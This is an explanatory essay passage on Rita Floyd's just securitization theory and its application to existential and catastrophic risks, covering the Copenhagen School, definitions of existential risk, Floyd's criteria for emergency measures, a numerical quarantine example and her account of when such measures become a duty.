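# Just securitization theory applied to existential and catastrophic risks

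## Securitization and existential risk

Just securitization theory is a set of moral criteria for emergency measures, such as quarantine, mass surveillance or the use of force by police, against grave threats. In *The Morality of Security* (2019), Rita Floyd, a political scientist at the University of Birmingham, developed criteria for when such measures are permissible by adapting just war theory, which covers when a war is permissible and how soldiers may fight it. In *The Duty to Secure* (2024), she asked when emergency measures are obligatory, and whether a state owes them only to its own population or also to people elsewhere.

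The literature on existential risk, which grew largely out of philosophy, concerns dangers that could end human history or permanently ruin its prospects. People who take these dangers seriously sometimes propose drastic remedies, and Floyd's criteria are a way to judge them. Combining the two literatures takes some care because Floyd built her theory on securitization, a concept from security studies with a contested history, and each literature uses the word "existential" differently.

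### How an issue becomes a security issue

The concept of securitization comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of researchers at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute whose best-known members are Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver. During the 1980s many scholars wanted to extend security studies beyond armies to welfare, human rights and the environment. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver objected that this extension had no clear limit, since any unmet human need could then count as a security problem. He proposed studying what people do when they call something a matter of security. On his account, using the word is a speech act, an utterance that performs an action, as making a promise does. An official who applies it to a development claims a special right to use whatever means are needed to block it.

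Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde turned the idea into a general model in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) lays out the model's parts. A securitizing actor, usually someone with authority, makes a securitizing move by declaring that something faces an immediate threat to its existence. The thing under threat, called the referent object, is most often a state, but it can be an industry, a religious community or a local species. The move succeeds if the relevant audience, which may be the public or a small circle of fellow politicians or officers, accepts the claim. The actor can then take emergency measures that break the normal rules. Before the move, the issue may have been an ordinary political one, open to public argument and subject to the usual procedures, a condition the Copenhagen authors call politicization.

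Terrorism is the usual example. Traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorists do, yet governments treat road deaths as routine and have responded to terrorism since 2001 with surveillance, suspended rights and wars. The Copenhagen School wanted to explain how such differences arise, and deliberately set aside whether a given threat is real. Issues become security issues when an actor has them "staged as existential threats", a phrase from the 1998 book quoted in E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border*.

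The audience is the weakest part of the model. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2015), in *'Securitization' revisited*, point out that the model's inventors barely defined the term, and that a government may face several audiences at once. They cite the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003, when Tony Blair failed to persuade the public but won the vote in Parliament. The securitization failed if the test is public assent, but the invasion still went ahead.

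Floyd's *Symposium introduction* opens a journal exchange with four critics of her book. In it, she counts something as securitization when the actor uses measures that most reasonable people would ordinarily find unacceptable, largely because of the harm or violence they involve or risk. A speech that an audience approves of is not enough. Securitization does not require suspending the law, either. For example, a parliament may pass emergency legislation, or a government may use its existing security services against a kind of problem they have not handled before.

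One of the four critics, the security scholar Paul Roe, thinks that this definition fails to distinguish securitization from ordinary politics. He identifies securitization by its process, a rush to decide without debate, and notes that a legislature can approve deportations or detention after slow and proper deliberation. Floyd replies that ordinary politics can do harm, but without the claim that something's survival is at stake. This answers Roe's objection, though it also means that a statute legislators debate for a year can be a securitization, provided its backers present it as the answer to a threat to survival and its provisions are harsh enough. Another critic, the law professor Fiona de Londras, makes the opposite objection, that a theory of exceptional measures may entirely miss the many counterterrorism laws since 2001 that were designed to be permanent. Floyd concedes the point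 and says that such standing arrangements need an ethics too, though perhaps not the same one.

### Why many scholars prefer ordinary politics

Desecuritization returns an issue from emergency to ordinary bargaining. Lene Hansen notes in *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2011) that Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde call it the preferred "long-range option", and she traces this preference to the Cold War. Wæver had been studying Europe between 1960 and 1990, when the communist governments of Eastern Europe regarded almost any social contact with the West as a danger to the survival of their system. This gave them a pretext for repression. Western advocates of détente tried to reassure those governments so that they would see pressure for change as a challenge for ordinary politics. Wæver, who summed up the approach as "less security, more politics!", thinks it softened the regimes and helped create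 the conditions for the revolutions of 1989.

The claim behind this history is that if elites decide what counts as a security problem, they can always use the label to keep control of an issue. Jonna Nyman's *What is the value of security?* (2016) lists the effects that Wæver considers inevitable: a logic of necessity, a narrower range of choices, and more power for a smaller elite. Floyd shares most of these worries and also worries about unintended harm to people. She gives the example of Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian electrician whom armed police in London wrongly suspected of terrorism and shot dead as he travelled to work in 2005.

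Wæver also doubted that environmental damage should be called a security problem. The language of security suggests an enemy that acts deliberately and makes defence the state's job, whereas environmental damage is mostly a by-product of what people do for other reasons. Much the same is true of several existential risks.

Critical scholars have never all preferred desecuritization. Nyman explains that the Welsh School equates security with emancipation and regards it as something to pursue, and some writers want governments to securitize climate change because ordinary politics has moved too slowly. Wæver himself allows exceptions. Hansen quotes his view that responsibility will occasionally require securitization "in order to block the worst". But Wæver rejects any general principle for recognizing those occasions, because he holds that each political situation is unique and that the people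 who choose must answer for the choice.

Floyd disagrees with Wæver here. Some threats are real whatever anyone says about them, and her usual example is a widespread and highly lethal infectious disease. If emergency measures against such a disease are permissible, a scholar who always favours ordinary politics will sometimes be wrong. Floyd later wrote that the Covid-19 pandemic had unsettled the belief that desecuritization is morally superior. The disease example is a weaker argument against Wæver than it looks, since he had always allowed for exceptions. Her better argument is about accountability. If a default has no conditions for departing from it, a government is free to announce that the exception has arrived, and its critics can say little except that they distrust the announcement. The criminologist Ian Loader, a sympathetic contributor to the same exchange, admits that academic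 attacks on securitization mostly lack grounds of this kind and rest on a general suspicion. With criteria, a critic can say what has gone wrong, for example that the threat was imaginary or that the harm outweighed the good.

In his 2020 review of *The Morality of Security*, Matt McDonald observes that talk of real threats fits poorly with a theory about how people construct them. Floyd answers that the Copenhagen School chose not to study whether threats are real but never denied that some are, and she quotes Wæver's own remark that "lots of real threats exist". Her answer resolves the contradiction, but it does not make it easier to find out which threats are real, which is usually what people dispute when a danger has no precedent.

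### Existential threats and existential risks

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In a later paper, *Existential Risk*, he specified that the extinction must be premature and that the potential is for desirable development. The word "premature" matters because, as Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the heat death of the universe will eventually end humanity anyway, so extinction can count as a catastrophe only if it comes early.

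Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential risk more briefly, as one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*). Ord adds that he does not mean to exclude the value of animals, the environment or whatever beings come after *Homo sapiens*. Under both philosophers' definitions, a catastrophe can qualify even if everyone survives, as with a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow.

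Global catastrophic risk is the wider term, for a risk of very great worldwide harm that need not be permanent. Bostrom called global disasters from which humanity could recover "endurable", but added that this did not make them acceptable. One of his examples was a world war fought with conventional weapons. A pandemic that kills millions and then subsides belongs in the same class.

Floyd uses "existential threat" to mean a danger that is sufficiently likely to destroy a referent object or its essential character, which is a different concept from existential risk. Possible referent objects include political and social orders, ecosystems, non-human species and individual people. Suppose that a group of officers plans to seize the parliament of a small democracy and abolish elections. The plot is an existential threat to that democracy because it would end democratic rule, even if every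 citizen survived. It is not an existential risk, because humanity's prospects would be much the same and the country might be voting again in ten years.

Bostrom himself gives the other example, a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade. Though horrible, it would count for him as an endurable global risk because humanity could eventually recover. He notes that it might still be terminal for the ethnic groups it persecuted. Another version of *Existential Risks* classes genocide as a "local terminal risk" for the same reason. For Floyd, the danger to those groups would be an existential threat without the qualifier "local".

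Some existential risks are also not existential threats in Floyd's sense. A one-in-a-million chance of human extinction is an existential risk, but Floyd calls something an existential threat only if it is sufficiently probable. A warning about extinction therefore does not satisfy her theory just by using the word "existential". It is a separate question whether humanity as a whole can be a referent object, as Nathan Sears proposed under the name of existential security.

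### What Floyd takes from just war theory

In both war and securitization, people in authority set aside rules they would otherwise have to follow, bystanders are often harmed, and the stated purpose may hide another. Just war theorists have spent centuries trying to make wars rarer and less destructive, and they sort their criteria by stage: the resort to war (*jus ad bellum*), conduct within it (*jus in bello*) and, in more recent work, its ending and aftermath. Floyd divides her criteria in the same way, with five for starting emergency measures, three for carrying them out and three for ending them. The criteria for starting can count in a measure's favour only if the threat is real and its target is worth protecting.

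Floyd could not adopt the just war criteria unchanged. Many emergency measures, unlike war, involve no killing, and a virus or a flood has no commander whose aggression could provide a just cause. Because groups other than states can securitize, she also drops the traditional requirement that only a legitimate authority may act. She leaves actual wars, drone strikes and similar uses of force short of war to just war theory.

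Some critics distrust the theory's roots in the just war tradition because that tradition is Christian and Western in origin. Others think that writing rules for war makes war respectable, and McDonald sees the same danger in rules for emergencies. He also raises the old problem of establishing an actor's real motives, and doubts that one list of criteria can cover measures as different as armed force, geoengineering and development aid. Floyd answers the charge of making emergencies respectable by saying that she aims to reduce their number, and her criteria are so strict that she admits perhaps no real case has ever met them. Loader objects that officials in a crisis have no time for moral philosophy. Floyd replies that they sometimes do. In Britain, two weeks passed between Boris Johnson's first advice that people with coronavirus symptoms stay at home and the legal start of lockdown.

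People have had much longer than a fortnight to consider many of the measures now proposed against existential and global catastrophic risks. Governments have already imposed lockdowns. Other proposals include global surveillance for signs of a coming catastrophe, a ban on superintelligent AI, state orders to withdraw AI models from use, and attacks on AI projects. Some private groups also favour taking direct action themselves. The question is which of these measures could meet Floyd's criteria given the right evidence, and which could not meet them on any evidence that anyone is likely to have.

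## The tests for starting and carrying out emergency measures

Floyd's tests apply only to extraordinary measures, so users must first decide whether a measure is extraordinary. Emergency legislation is, and so is using the security services against a new kind of problem. Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or ordinary emergency measures*, draws the line for liberal democracies at existing non-emergency law, so whatever a government can do under that law is ordinary. Her chapter *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, from *The Duty to Secure*, gives examples from British policing. Holding a terrorism suspect for up to 96 hours, as the police may do with other suspects, is ordinary politics, but holding the suspect for 14 days requires special powers and counts as securitization.

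New laws can also be ordinary, as long as they fit with how a government normally behaves, and ordinary laws can be coercive. In the same chapter, Floyd imagines a city of 500,000 people that is running out of water. She considers a law that makes it a crime to wash a car ordinary politics. She counts soldiers guarding the reservoirs and drones that catch people breaking the water limits as extraordinary. But she also counts heavy fines and criminal records for breaking those limits as extraordinary, which is hard to reconcile with treating the car-washing law as ordinary. The difference seems to be one of degree. She has no legal baseline for autocracies and private groups, so she relies on the judgement of reasonable people.

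### Real threats

The first of the five criteria for starting, just reason, is that there must be an objective existential threat. Floyd uses "objective" in an evidence-relative sense, taken from the philosopher Derek Parfit, so the threat does not have to be certain. An evidence-relative judgement depends on what the available evidence gives people decisive reason to believe, rather than on everything that is actually true, as a fact-relative judgement does. Floyd argues in *When Is Securitization Morally Required?* that anyone who insisted on fact-relative judgements could act only after the event. Governments build roads and schools according to population forecasts, and nobody thinks they should wait for the population to change first.

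A government that closes a city to stop what all the data suggest is a deadly virus therefore has a just reason, even if the virus later proves mild. A ruler who invents a plague does not have a just reason, even if a real plague is spreading unnoticed. Floyd also holds officials culpable if the evidence they gather does not come close to the facts. Evidence for a just reason could include mortality figures, intercepted plans or measurements of a failing water supply. A danger does not provide a just reason if it is imaginary, or if it is real but too small or improbable to threaten anything's survival or essential character.

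Floyd sorts threats by origin into three types:

- An agent-intended threat comes from someone who means to do harm, such as a state that manipulates a neighbour's elections.
- An agent-caused threat is a by-product of what people do. They may not realize the danger, as with much of the history of climate change, or they may neglect to prevent harm that they could have foreseen.
- An agent-lacking threat, such as a drought or a disease that mosquitoes carry, does not start with human beings at all.

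A threat can change type. Dengue fever begins with mosquitoes, but the threat becomes partly agent-caused when an infected person goes out, gets bitten and so helps to spread the disease. In a 2021 talk, Floyd also classed Covid-19 as agent-caused. A threat's origin affects the available remedies, since a government can sometimes warn or bargain with people but cannot do so with a virus.

Floyd also classifies threats by whether they are lethal and whether they are direct. A terrorist campaign is a direct lethal threat because it kills people. If a lake that feeds a region turns toxic and famine follows, the threat to the lake is an indirect lethal threat to the people. A disease that disables without killing is a direct non-lethal threat. In an indirect non-lethal threat, damage to something else leaves people unable to live as human beings should. Floyd treats the manipulated election as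 non-lethal.

The distinction matters because a strict rule allows lethal force only against lethal threats. In 2018 the United States sent 5,900 armed personnel, with authority to use lethal force if necessary, to support border guards facing a caravan of Central American migrants. Floyd says her theory forbids this. She also mentions air strikes as a possible response to election interference, though she warns that not all of her illustrations would pass the tests for conduct. Under this rule, air strikes likely to kill people would fail, because the interference itself kills no one.

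### The protected and the protectors

Emergency measures are justified only if the threat is real and the thing threatened, called the referent object, deserves protection. In Floyd's theory, a referent object that serves basic human needs is just. She recognizes two such needs, physical health and autonomy. Human beings qualify because they are valuable in themselves. An ecosystem or a species qualifies only by contributing to the needs of a sufficiently large group of people. A political order must meet at least a minimum of its own people's needs and respect those of outsiders. Floyd concludes that only democratic states qualify, since only they protect autonomy.

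The evidence here is how a regime's people live, whether they can choose and criticize their rulers, and how the regime treats its neighbours. In *Interview* (E-International Relations, 2021), Floyd describes soldiers in Myanmar firing live rounds at unarmed protesters to keep the military government in power. Even if the danger to that government was real, the government was not entitled to defend itself with emergency measures. An autocracy may still protect its population from an epidemic, because the referent object is then the people, not the regime. A just reason and a just referent object together make up what Floyd calls the just cause.

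Right intention means that the actor sincerely aims to protect the referent object it has named. Intentions can't be observed directly, so the evidence has to come from the actor's conduct, such as whether the measures fit the stated danger, who benefits from them, and what officials write to one another in private. In the interview *The ethics of securitisation*, Floyd recalls that when the Clinton administration declared the environment a matter of national security, the main result was that the Department of Defense cleaned up its own toxic bases. The cleanup was worthwhile, but it fell far short of making the environment safe for present and future generations. Floyd calls securitization agent-benefiting when its chief beneficiary is the actor rather than the referent object.

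This concept also helps explain why Floyd thinks she can omit a requirement of legitimate authority. Some just war theorists replace it with a looser requirement, that a non-state group represent the people it claims to act for. She considers even that superfluous, because a sincere actor protecting something that deserves protection is already unlikely to be serving itself. Her tests also don't require any audience to consent. In the journal exchange between Floyd, Loader and colleagues, Loader calls this perhaps the most surprising gap in the list and reports that Floyd relies on the basic needs requirement to serve an equivalent purpose.

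The replacements settle what an actor may protect and for what purpose, but not who is entitled to decide for everyone else. Suppose a health minister sincerely and correctly believes that a curfew will save thousands of lives, but nine in ten residents reject it. The minister can still satisfy every criterion. Floyd could answer that lives are no less worth saving because a majority has misjudged the danger. But residents who lose their freedom of movement also lose some autonomy, which is one of the two basic needs in her theory, so their refusal ought at least to count among the harms.

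### Harms and alternatives

Macro-proportionality compares the expected good of the whole undertaking with its expected harm. Floyd counts only the good specified in the just cause. If a curfew against a virus also reduces burglary, that reduction does not count in its favour. All expected harm counts, including harm to threateners, bystanders and the people the measures should protect. This asymmetry is deliberate, because otherwise a government could justify almost any emergency by adding up its useful side effects.

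To meet the criterion, a government needs to forecast both sides of the balance and keep revising that forecast. Floyd told E-International Relations that the balance can be favourable at first and unfavourable some months later, as harm to the economy and to patients with other illnesses accumulates. A measure fails the criterion if the balance is unfavourable from the outset, or if officials continue the measure after the balance becomes unfavourable.

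Chance of success is a comparative test. The available evidence must suggest that emergency measures are more likely to achieve the just cause than less harmful alternatives, including ordinary politics and deliberately doing nothing. A curfew, for example, fails the test if free vaccines and good advice would probably work as well. Emergency measures do not have to be likely to succeed in absolute terms, which matters to weak groups facing strong opponents. The government also does not have to try the alternatives first, because last resort is a condition of the duty to act, not of the permission to act.

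### Carrying the measures out

Once emergency measures have begun, three more criteria apply to the people who carry them out. Floyd names them proportionality, necessity and discrimination, after the corresponding terms in just war theory. She explains that she chose the first two names only to tell the criteria apart, and that both draw on the older ideas of proportionality and necessity. Since "proportionality" has two meanings in the theory, the plainer labels "targeted measures", "least harm" and "respect for certain human rights" are less likely to confuse.

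Targeted measures are appropriate to the threat that gave rise to the emergency and aim only at that threat. Targeting concerns the purpose of each power, whereas macro-proportionality concerns whether the whole enterprise does more good than harm. If police collect travel records to trace a virus and then use them to find people who owe tax, they breach the targeting rule, even if the tracing saves so many lives that the emergency as a whole remains proportionate. Published limits on each power and audits of its use would be the natural evidence of whether measures are targeted.

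The least-harm criterion has three parts. Those who apply the measures must judge them effective, the measures must be intended to cause or risk as little overall harm as possible, and they must do less harm to the referent object than abandoning them would. The last part can rule out measures meant to protect a democracy. In *The ethics of securitisation*, Floyd notes that counterterrorism in the West has damaged privacy, free expression and even the rule of law, and asks whether it has harmed the integrity of democracy more than terrorism has. If it has, the policy fails this criterion even if it has stopped many plots.

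Finally, officials must respect a limited number of relevant human rights. In just war theory, discrimination means distinguishing combatants from civilians. Floyd's version protects bystanders, suspects and even people who really are dangerous. The list of rights has to be limited because emergency measures nearly always infringe some right. A rule protecting every right would forbid quarantine, for example. Torturing a suspect would clearly fail this test. Evidence of compliance might include access to a lawyer, humane conditions of detention and an independent inquiry when someone dies.

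A government can therefore be right to start emergency measures and still apply some of them wrongly.

### An invented epidemic

Floyd works largely with stylized cases, as analytical just war theorists do. Brown (2025), in *The duty to secure and the Just war*, thinks the analytical version of just war theory limits how far Floyd's ideas apply. A numerical example makes the difficulties easier to see. Neither the example nor its verdicts are Floyd's.

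A new virus reaches a port city of one million people in a democracy. Early data suggest that it kills 10 per cent of those it infects. Epidemiologists see a 20 per cent chance that they have missed many mild cases and that the true rate is 1 per cent. Weighted by these probabilities, the average fatality rate is 8.2 per cent. The government can do nothing, rely on advice and sick pay, or impose a six-week quarantine in which police close the roads and keep residents at home.

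| Response | Expected infections | Expected deaths from the virus | Chance of halting the outbreak within six weeks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 200,000 | 16,400 | 5% |
| Advice and sick pay | 100,000 | 8,200 | 30% |
| Quarantine | 20,000 | 1,640 | 75% |

The **just reason** test is met, because even at the lower death rate, 2,000 people would die if the government did nothing. The probability of death can be judged for each resident or for the population as a whole. The average resident's risk is only about 1.6 per cent, which might not seem a "sufficiently high probability", but Floyd used excess deaths across the population when she discussed Covid-19 with E-International Relations, which favours judging the population as a whole. The threat is direct and lethal. It is agent-lacking in origin and becomes partly agent-caused once residents infect one another.

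The quarantine meets the **just referent object** test because the residents it is meant to save are human beings. It would fail this test if the mayor had instead named the city's reputation among cruise companies as the thing to save.

Judging by its conduct, the government meets the test of **right intention**. Its order covers every kind of gathering, and it is keeping the next election on its scheduled date. An order that banned opposition rallies but allowed football matches would suggest another motive.

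The quarantine passes the test of **macro-proportionality**, though this depends on the death rate. It prevents 6,560 more deaths from the virus than advice and sick pay would. If it also causes 300 deaths by delaying treatment for cancer and heart disease, it saves 6,260 lives overall. If each person saved lives for another 30 years, that is about 188,000 years of life. A million people spend six weeks in quarantine, or about 115,000 years in total. The quarantine would therefore be worthwhile even if a week of it were as bad as losing a week of life.

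At a death rate of 1 per cent, the result is much less clear. The quarantine would save a net 500 lives, or 15,000 years, for the same 115,000 years of confinement. It would be proportionate only if being in quarantine reduced the value of a week by less than about 13 per cent, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it does. If better data established this lower death rate after a fortnight, the original decision would still have been justified on the evidence at the time, but the government would have to reassess whether the remaining four weeks were proportionate.

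The quarantine saves a net 14,460 lives compared with doing nothing, more than twice as many as it saves compared with advice and sick pay. Floyd's criterion, as worded, does not specify which comparison to use. The larger figure overstates the quarantine's benefit because it includes lives that milder measures would have saved anyway.

The quarantine meets the **chance of success** criterion because it has a 75 per cent chance of halting the outbreak, against 30 per cent for the milder policy. But the criterion only ranks the options by their chances, so the quarantine would still come first with a lead of one percentage point. Macro-proportionality alone would then have to rule out a very harmful measure with a tiny advantage, and it could do so only if officials counted just the good the quarantine does beyond what the milder policy would do.

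**Whether the measures are targeted depends on how the police use their powers.** Using checkpoints to enforce the quarantine meets this test, but using them to search for illegal migrants does not.

**The least harmful measure depends on where the cases are.** If infections are spread across the city, quarantining all of it may be the least harmful measure that works. But if nearly all of them are in three districts with 300,000 inhabitants, and closing those would be just as effective, confining the other 700,000 people is unjustified. The same criterion rules out shooting a man who runs from a checkpoint, because few residents carry the virus and soldiers can catch and test him, which is far less harmful. The rule on lethal force does not by itself protect him, since the virus is lethal.

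Whether the measures meet the test of **respect for human rights** depends on how the city treats the people it confines. They could reasonably expect food, medical care and a way to challenge their detention before a judge. Forcing residents to take an untested vaccine would be much harder to defend.

In this case, the tests permit the government to start emergency measures, with three conditions on how it carries them out. The death rate affects this result more than anything else, and it is the figure officials know least well when they have to decide.

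### Security without emergencies

Roe argues that securitization consists in a rushed process, "silence and speed". If he is right, criteria about harm address the wrong thing. Floyd answers, in the exchange by Floyd and colleagues, that process and result are hard to separate. The growing power of a small elite, which worried Wæver, is itself a result. Surveillance that invades citizens' privacy also damages democracy, even if a parliament considered it carefully.

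Roe also objects more broadly that Floyd recognizes only one way of providing security, which he calls the logic of elimination. He contrasts it with two others, using the example of a wave of burglaries by disaffected young people. Under the logic of elimination, the police arrest and imprison the burglars. Under a logic of management, householders put up fences and alarms, which leave the burglars at large but make break-ins less likely. Under a logic of transformation, youth centres teach skills that lead to jobs, and the young people stop being a danger. States use the same logics on a larger scale. Switzerland's mass reserve army, for example, cannot remove a potential invader, but it would inflict heavy losses in an invasion. Roe concludes that Floyd has written a theory of justified harm and not a morality of security.

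Floyd answers that Roe cannot consistently call her definition both too narrow and too weak to separate security from ordinary politics. This reply fails because a definition can leave out things that belong, such as the Swiss reservists, and also let in things that do not, such as a harsh law passed after long debate. In a better reply, she grants that management, like the permanent counterterrorism laws that de Londras raised, needs its own ethics, and says that she began with the exceptional cases because they are the hardest to justify. Greater harm calls for a higher threshold, so one set of criteria may not suit both exceptional measures and management. She suggests that principles for management would give more weight to fair procedure and to the consent of those affected. As far as she can see, transformation belongs with desecuritization.

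Roe associates management with risks whose source and timing are unknown, so that people can only limit the conditions in which harm might occur. Many catastrophic risks are like this. Floyd's eight criteria apply only to extraordinary measures, and stockpiling medicines and monitoring for new diseases are not always harsh enough to count as extraordinary.

### Time and ordinary politics

The port city example also supports Loader's complaint that officials in a crisis have no time for moral philosophy. Floyd acknowledges that some of the criteria are "hard to answer and potentially require much work", since an official must gather evidence, forecast the effects of several policies and compare them. Loader adds that officials may deny that the criteria apply to them. A government usually knows when it is at war, but often denies it when it is securitizing an issue.

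Floyd thinks securitization is more conscious than Loader allows. She answers the objection about the shortage of time by pointing to the slower emergencies and to the history of just war theory. Governments planning a war usually seek a mandate from the United Nations Security Council, and if they do not get one, they still try hard to justify themselves in legal or moral terms. They do this because the norms were familiar before the crisis began. She argues that if journalists and voters knew the criteria for emergency measures equally well, ministers would expect questions about them and think harder beforehand. This meets only part of the objection, because the numbers needed to apply the criteria have to come from the crisis itself. In the port city, officials could compare the options quickly only if epidemiologists had models ready and hospitals reported deaths promptly.

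Loader's deeper objection is that Floyd offers "a politics of radical limitation, not a politics of transformation". Loader argues that her criteria restrain a government that has turned to emergency powers, but do nothing to reduce the anxieties and social conflicts that make such powers attractive, or to help ordinary politics deal with danger before it becomes acute. Floyd replies that gradually moving from bad security practice to better is a modest kind of emancipation. She agrees that institutions matter, and names Loader's work with Neil Walker on making security more democratic as a good starting point for a theory of management.

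The port city example shows why this objection is hard to dismiss. Suppose that with a good network of local clinics, advice and sick pay would have had an 80 per cent chance of halting the outbreak, rather than 30 per cent. The quarantine would then fail the chance-of-success test, because its own chance is 75 per cent. If the city had closed those clinics years earlier to save money, the quarantine would pass, because the city's neglect had made the milder policy less likely to work.

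## When emergency measures become a duty and when they must end

Floyd's tests allow the government of the port city to impose a quarantine but do not oblige it to. It could begin with advice and sick pay instead. In *The Duty to Secure*, Floyd argues that emergency measures become a duty only once the government has tried the less harmful alternatives and they have failed.

*When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, the book's first chapter, calls the conditions for this duty "must cause", a play on "just cause". They are just cause, right intention, macro-proportionality and last resort. The chance-of-success test does not apply, because officials no longer have to predict that the alternatives will fail. The other conditions for starting securitization still apply, because nobody can have a duty to do something impermissible.

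The duty to use emergency measures arises from an earlier duty to use ordinary ones. Floyd thinks that a government facing a real threat to something worth protecting can hardly ever justify doing nothing, but at first it may decide how to respond. Suppose that 70 per cent of the people in Millville, her imaginary city with a failing water supply, demand emergency measures before ordinary ones have failed. In *States and the Obligation to Securitize*, the book's second chapter, she says that their demand does not make emergency measures obligatory any sooner. Until must cause is present, citizens have a right to protection but not to a particular kind of protection.

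### What counts as a last resort

Just war theorists disagree about what makes war a last resort, and Floyd (2019) compared three of their answers in *States, last resort and the obligation to securitize*. The strictest requires that nothing else remains to be done. A government could almost never show this, because it can always hold another round of talks or give an existing policy another month, so emergency measures would almost never be a duty. The loosest requires only that emergency measures look like the best option in advance. Officials can apply this test quickly, but it repeats the chance-of-success test.

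Floyd prefers a moderate answer, that plausible alternatives must have been tried at least once and have failed. She admits that trying them can cause harm by delaying the best response, but she limits the delay. Officials only have to try what they would ordinarily do, not invent new alternatives, and they can try several measures at once. For example, a health ministry can hand out mosquito nets while it runs a public information campaign.

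Sometimes a government already knows that the alternatives cannot work. If ballistic missiles are on their way, for example, it is too late for diplomacy, and the government must try to shoot them down if it can. Floyd demands trials of the alternatives because they produce evidence, so a government that already has the evidence does not need a trial. She allows that modelling may occasionally supply this evidence, as in vaccine research. But a government that is short of time still needs grounds for thinking that the milder policy would fail.

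### Why the best option can be optional

Floyd's view allows a government to choose something else even if a quarantine is the best way to save a city. This seems odd, and she concedes that it is hard to justify. She relies on supererogation, the idea that some acts are good to do but not wrong to leave undone. One of her examples is a nurse who works twelve hours instead of the contractual eight so that a colleague can attend a funeral. Floyd sees value in leaving such choices open and thinks that a forecast is too weak a reason to take them away. Once the alternatives have failed, officials know enough that stopping the threat matters more than their freedom to choose.

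The nurse is not a close parallel, because she gives up her own time, while a government that chooses the milder policy risks other people's lives. Its freedom to choose seems to matter little compared with those lives. Floyd's guiding principle partly allows for this. Under it, officials have a choice only if every option has some prospect of working and there is no "huge disparity" between their chances. The port city's quarantine had a 75 per cent chance of success, against 30 per cent for the milder policy. If that difference is huge, the government is not permitted to begin with the milder policy, even though nobody has tried it. Floyd gives no figure for a huge disparity, so the principle does not settle the port city's case.

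Her practical arguments are stronger. A state required to use emergency measures whenever they looked best might face ten such cases with money and personnel for only five. If it tried ordinary measures first, some of the threats would shrink, and it would learn which of the others needed an emergency response. A low threshold would also make the duty to use emergency measures conflict much more often with the duty to protect civil liberties.

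The philosopher Helen Frowe leaves less room for choice. She holds that someone who can rescue people by causing a lesser evil must do so, unless the psychological burden would seriously impede their own flourishing. Her example is a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it towards one workman. Floyd replies that the bystander has no alternative, so diverting the trolley is a last resort. If someone could put a car in the trolley's path and escape before the impact, they should try that first. The bystander would have a duty to divert the trolley only if the car failed to stop it.

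This reply works only if there is still time to divert the trolley after the crash. Suppose the car has a one-in-ten chance of stopping the trolley, and there is time to use the car or divert the trolley, but not both. Trying the car first would then probably leave the five to die. Floyd can avoid that result by treating the difference in the chances as huge, or by saying that the bystander already has enough evidence. Either way, a good enough forecast can create a duty before the alternative has been tried, which brings her closer to Frowe than she suggests.

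Kieran Oberman objects that leaders may not force people to bear a greater burden to help strangers than those people have a duty to bear. A war to rescue foreigners is therefore wrong if it would put a greater burden than that on soldiers and taxpayers. If it would not, and the war is otherwise just, it is a duty, so he concludes that no war is optional.

Floyd has to show that a government may do more than its duty at its citizens' expense, which she considers difficult. Justin Weinberg suggests that citizens could authorize such generosity through a fair democratic procedure, but Floyd cannot rely on this because her theory does not require public consent. She argues instead that an act can be good without justice requiring it. Most reasonable people, she thinks, would not call a state unjust for refusing to suffer heavy losses to save foreigners, but many would think it right for the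 state to accept those losses. She adds that voters empower representatives to decide for them, and that officials act for the state as a body distinct from its people.

Floyd's replies do not fully answer Oberman, who objects to leaders being generous with other people's lives. Soldiers who die in an optional war are just as badly off even if the state is a separate body. The replies also concern help for foreigners, so they cannot explain why a government may delay the best protection for its own people. Floyd needs the argument about evidence to explain that.

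### When costs cancel the duty

The sacrifice an act requires matters more to whether it is a duty than to whether it is permissible. Floyd borrows an example from Jeff McMahan, in which a stranger on a high bridge drops a $1,000 bill. A passer-by who can save the bill by stepping on it ought to do so, but has no duty to go over the edge to save it.

*States and the Obligation to Securitize* applies this reasoning to states that could protect people abroad. Such a state must first try its own ordinary remedies. If they fail, it has a duty to use emergency measures only if it has enough willing and able people to carry them out and neither the measures nor their consequences would make its own population seriously insecure. A country that would become a target for terrorists by helping an ally against them has no duty to help, even if plenty of its soldiers volunteer. If the government of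 the threatened country refuses help, sending forces would probably start a war and so fail macro-proportionality. That usually leaves sanctions and other measures from a distance.

If a state caused the danger, the burden that acting would place on it is a weaker excuse for not acting. Floyd imagines a rich country that dumps toxic waste in a poor one until cancer spreads and the fish that people live on are contaminated. The rich country must put this right, though it may try ordinary remedies before emergency ones.

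A just state's duty to its own population is absolute once must cause is present. Floyd bases this on the social contract, the idea that people accept a state's authority in return for protection. If too few soldiers or doctors volunteer, the state may conscript them, and if it still cannot cope, it must ask other countries for help. The duty never requires a measure that would do more harm than good, because macro-proportionality has already ruled such measures out. Floyd argues that a government cannot accept that a measure's benefits justify its harms and then refuse to act because of those harms.

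A duty to take emergency measures does not relax the rules for carrying them out. Torture remains wrong even as a last resort, though Floyd thinks it may then be easier to excuse.

### How long to keep trying

Floyd calls the right length of time to try ordinary measures the sufficient-time gap. It must be long enough for those measures to fail, but short enough not to endanger people unnecessarily. She illustrates it with several invented cases, including one near the short end of the range and one near the long end.

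In Dengue threat, a subtropical developing country called Gabenia has an unprecedented outbreak of dengue fever. Favourable weather has increased the number of infected mosquitoes, many patients develop the severe form of the disease, and child deaths have reached record numbers. The ordinary response is to teach people to seal water containers and empty standing water, hand out nets and repellent, and ask everyone to stay indoors at dawn and dusk. An emergency response might include curfews enforced by soldiers, confinement of infected people in special areas, compulsory vaccination and military fumigation.

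The ordinary response fails if new infections do not fall by a statistically significant amount. Floyd expects it to be clear within days or weeks whether the response has failed. If Gabenia lacks the soldiers to enforce a curfew, it must then seek help.

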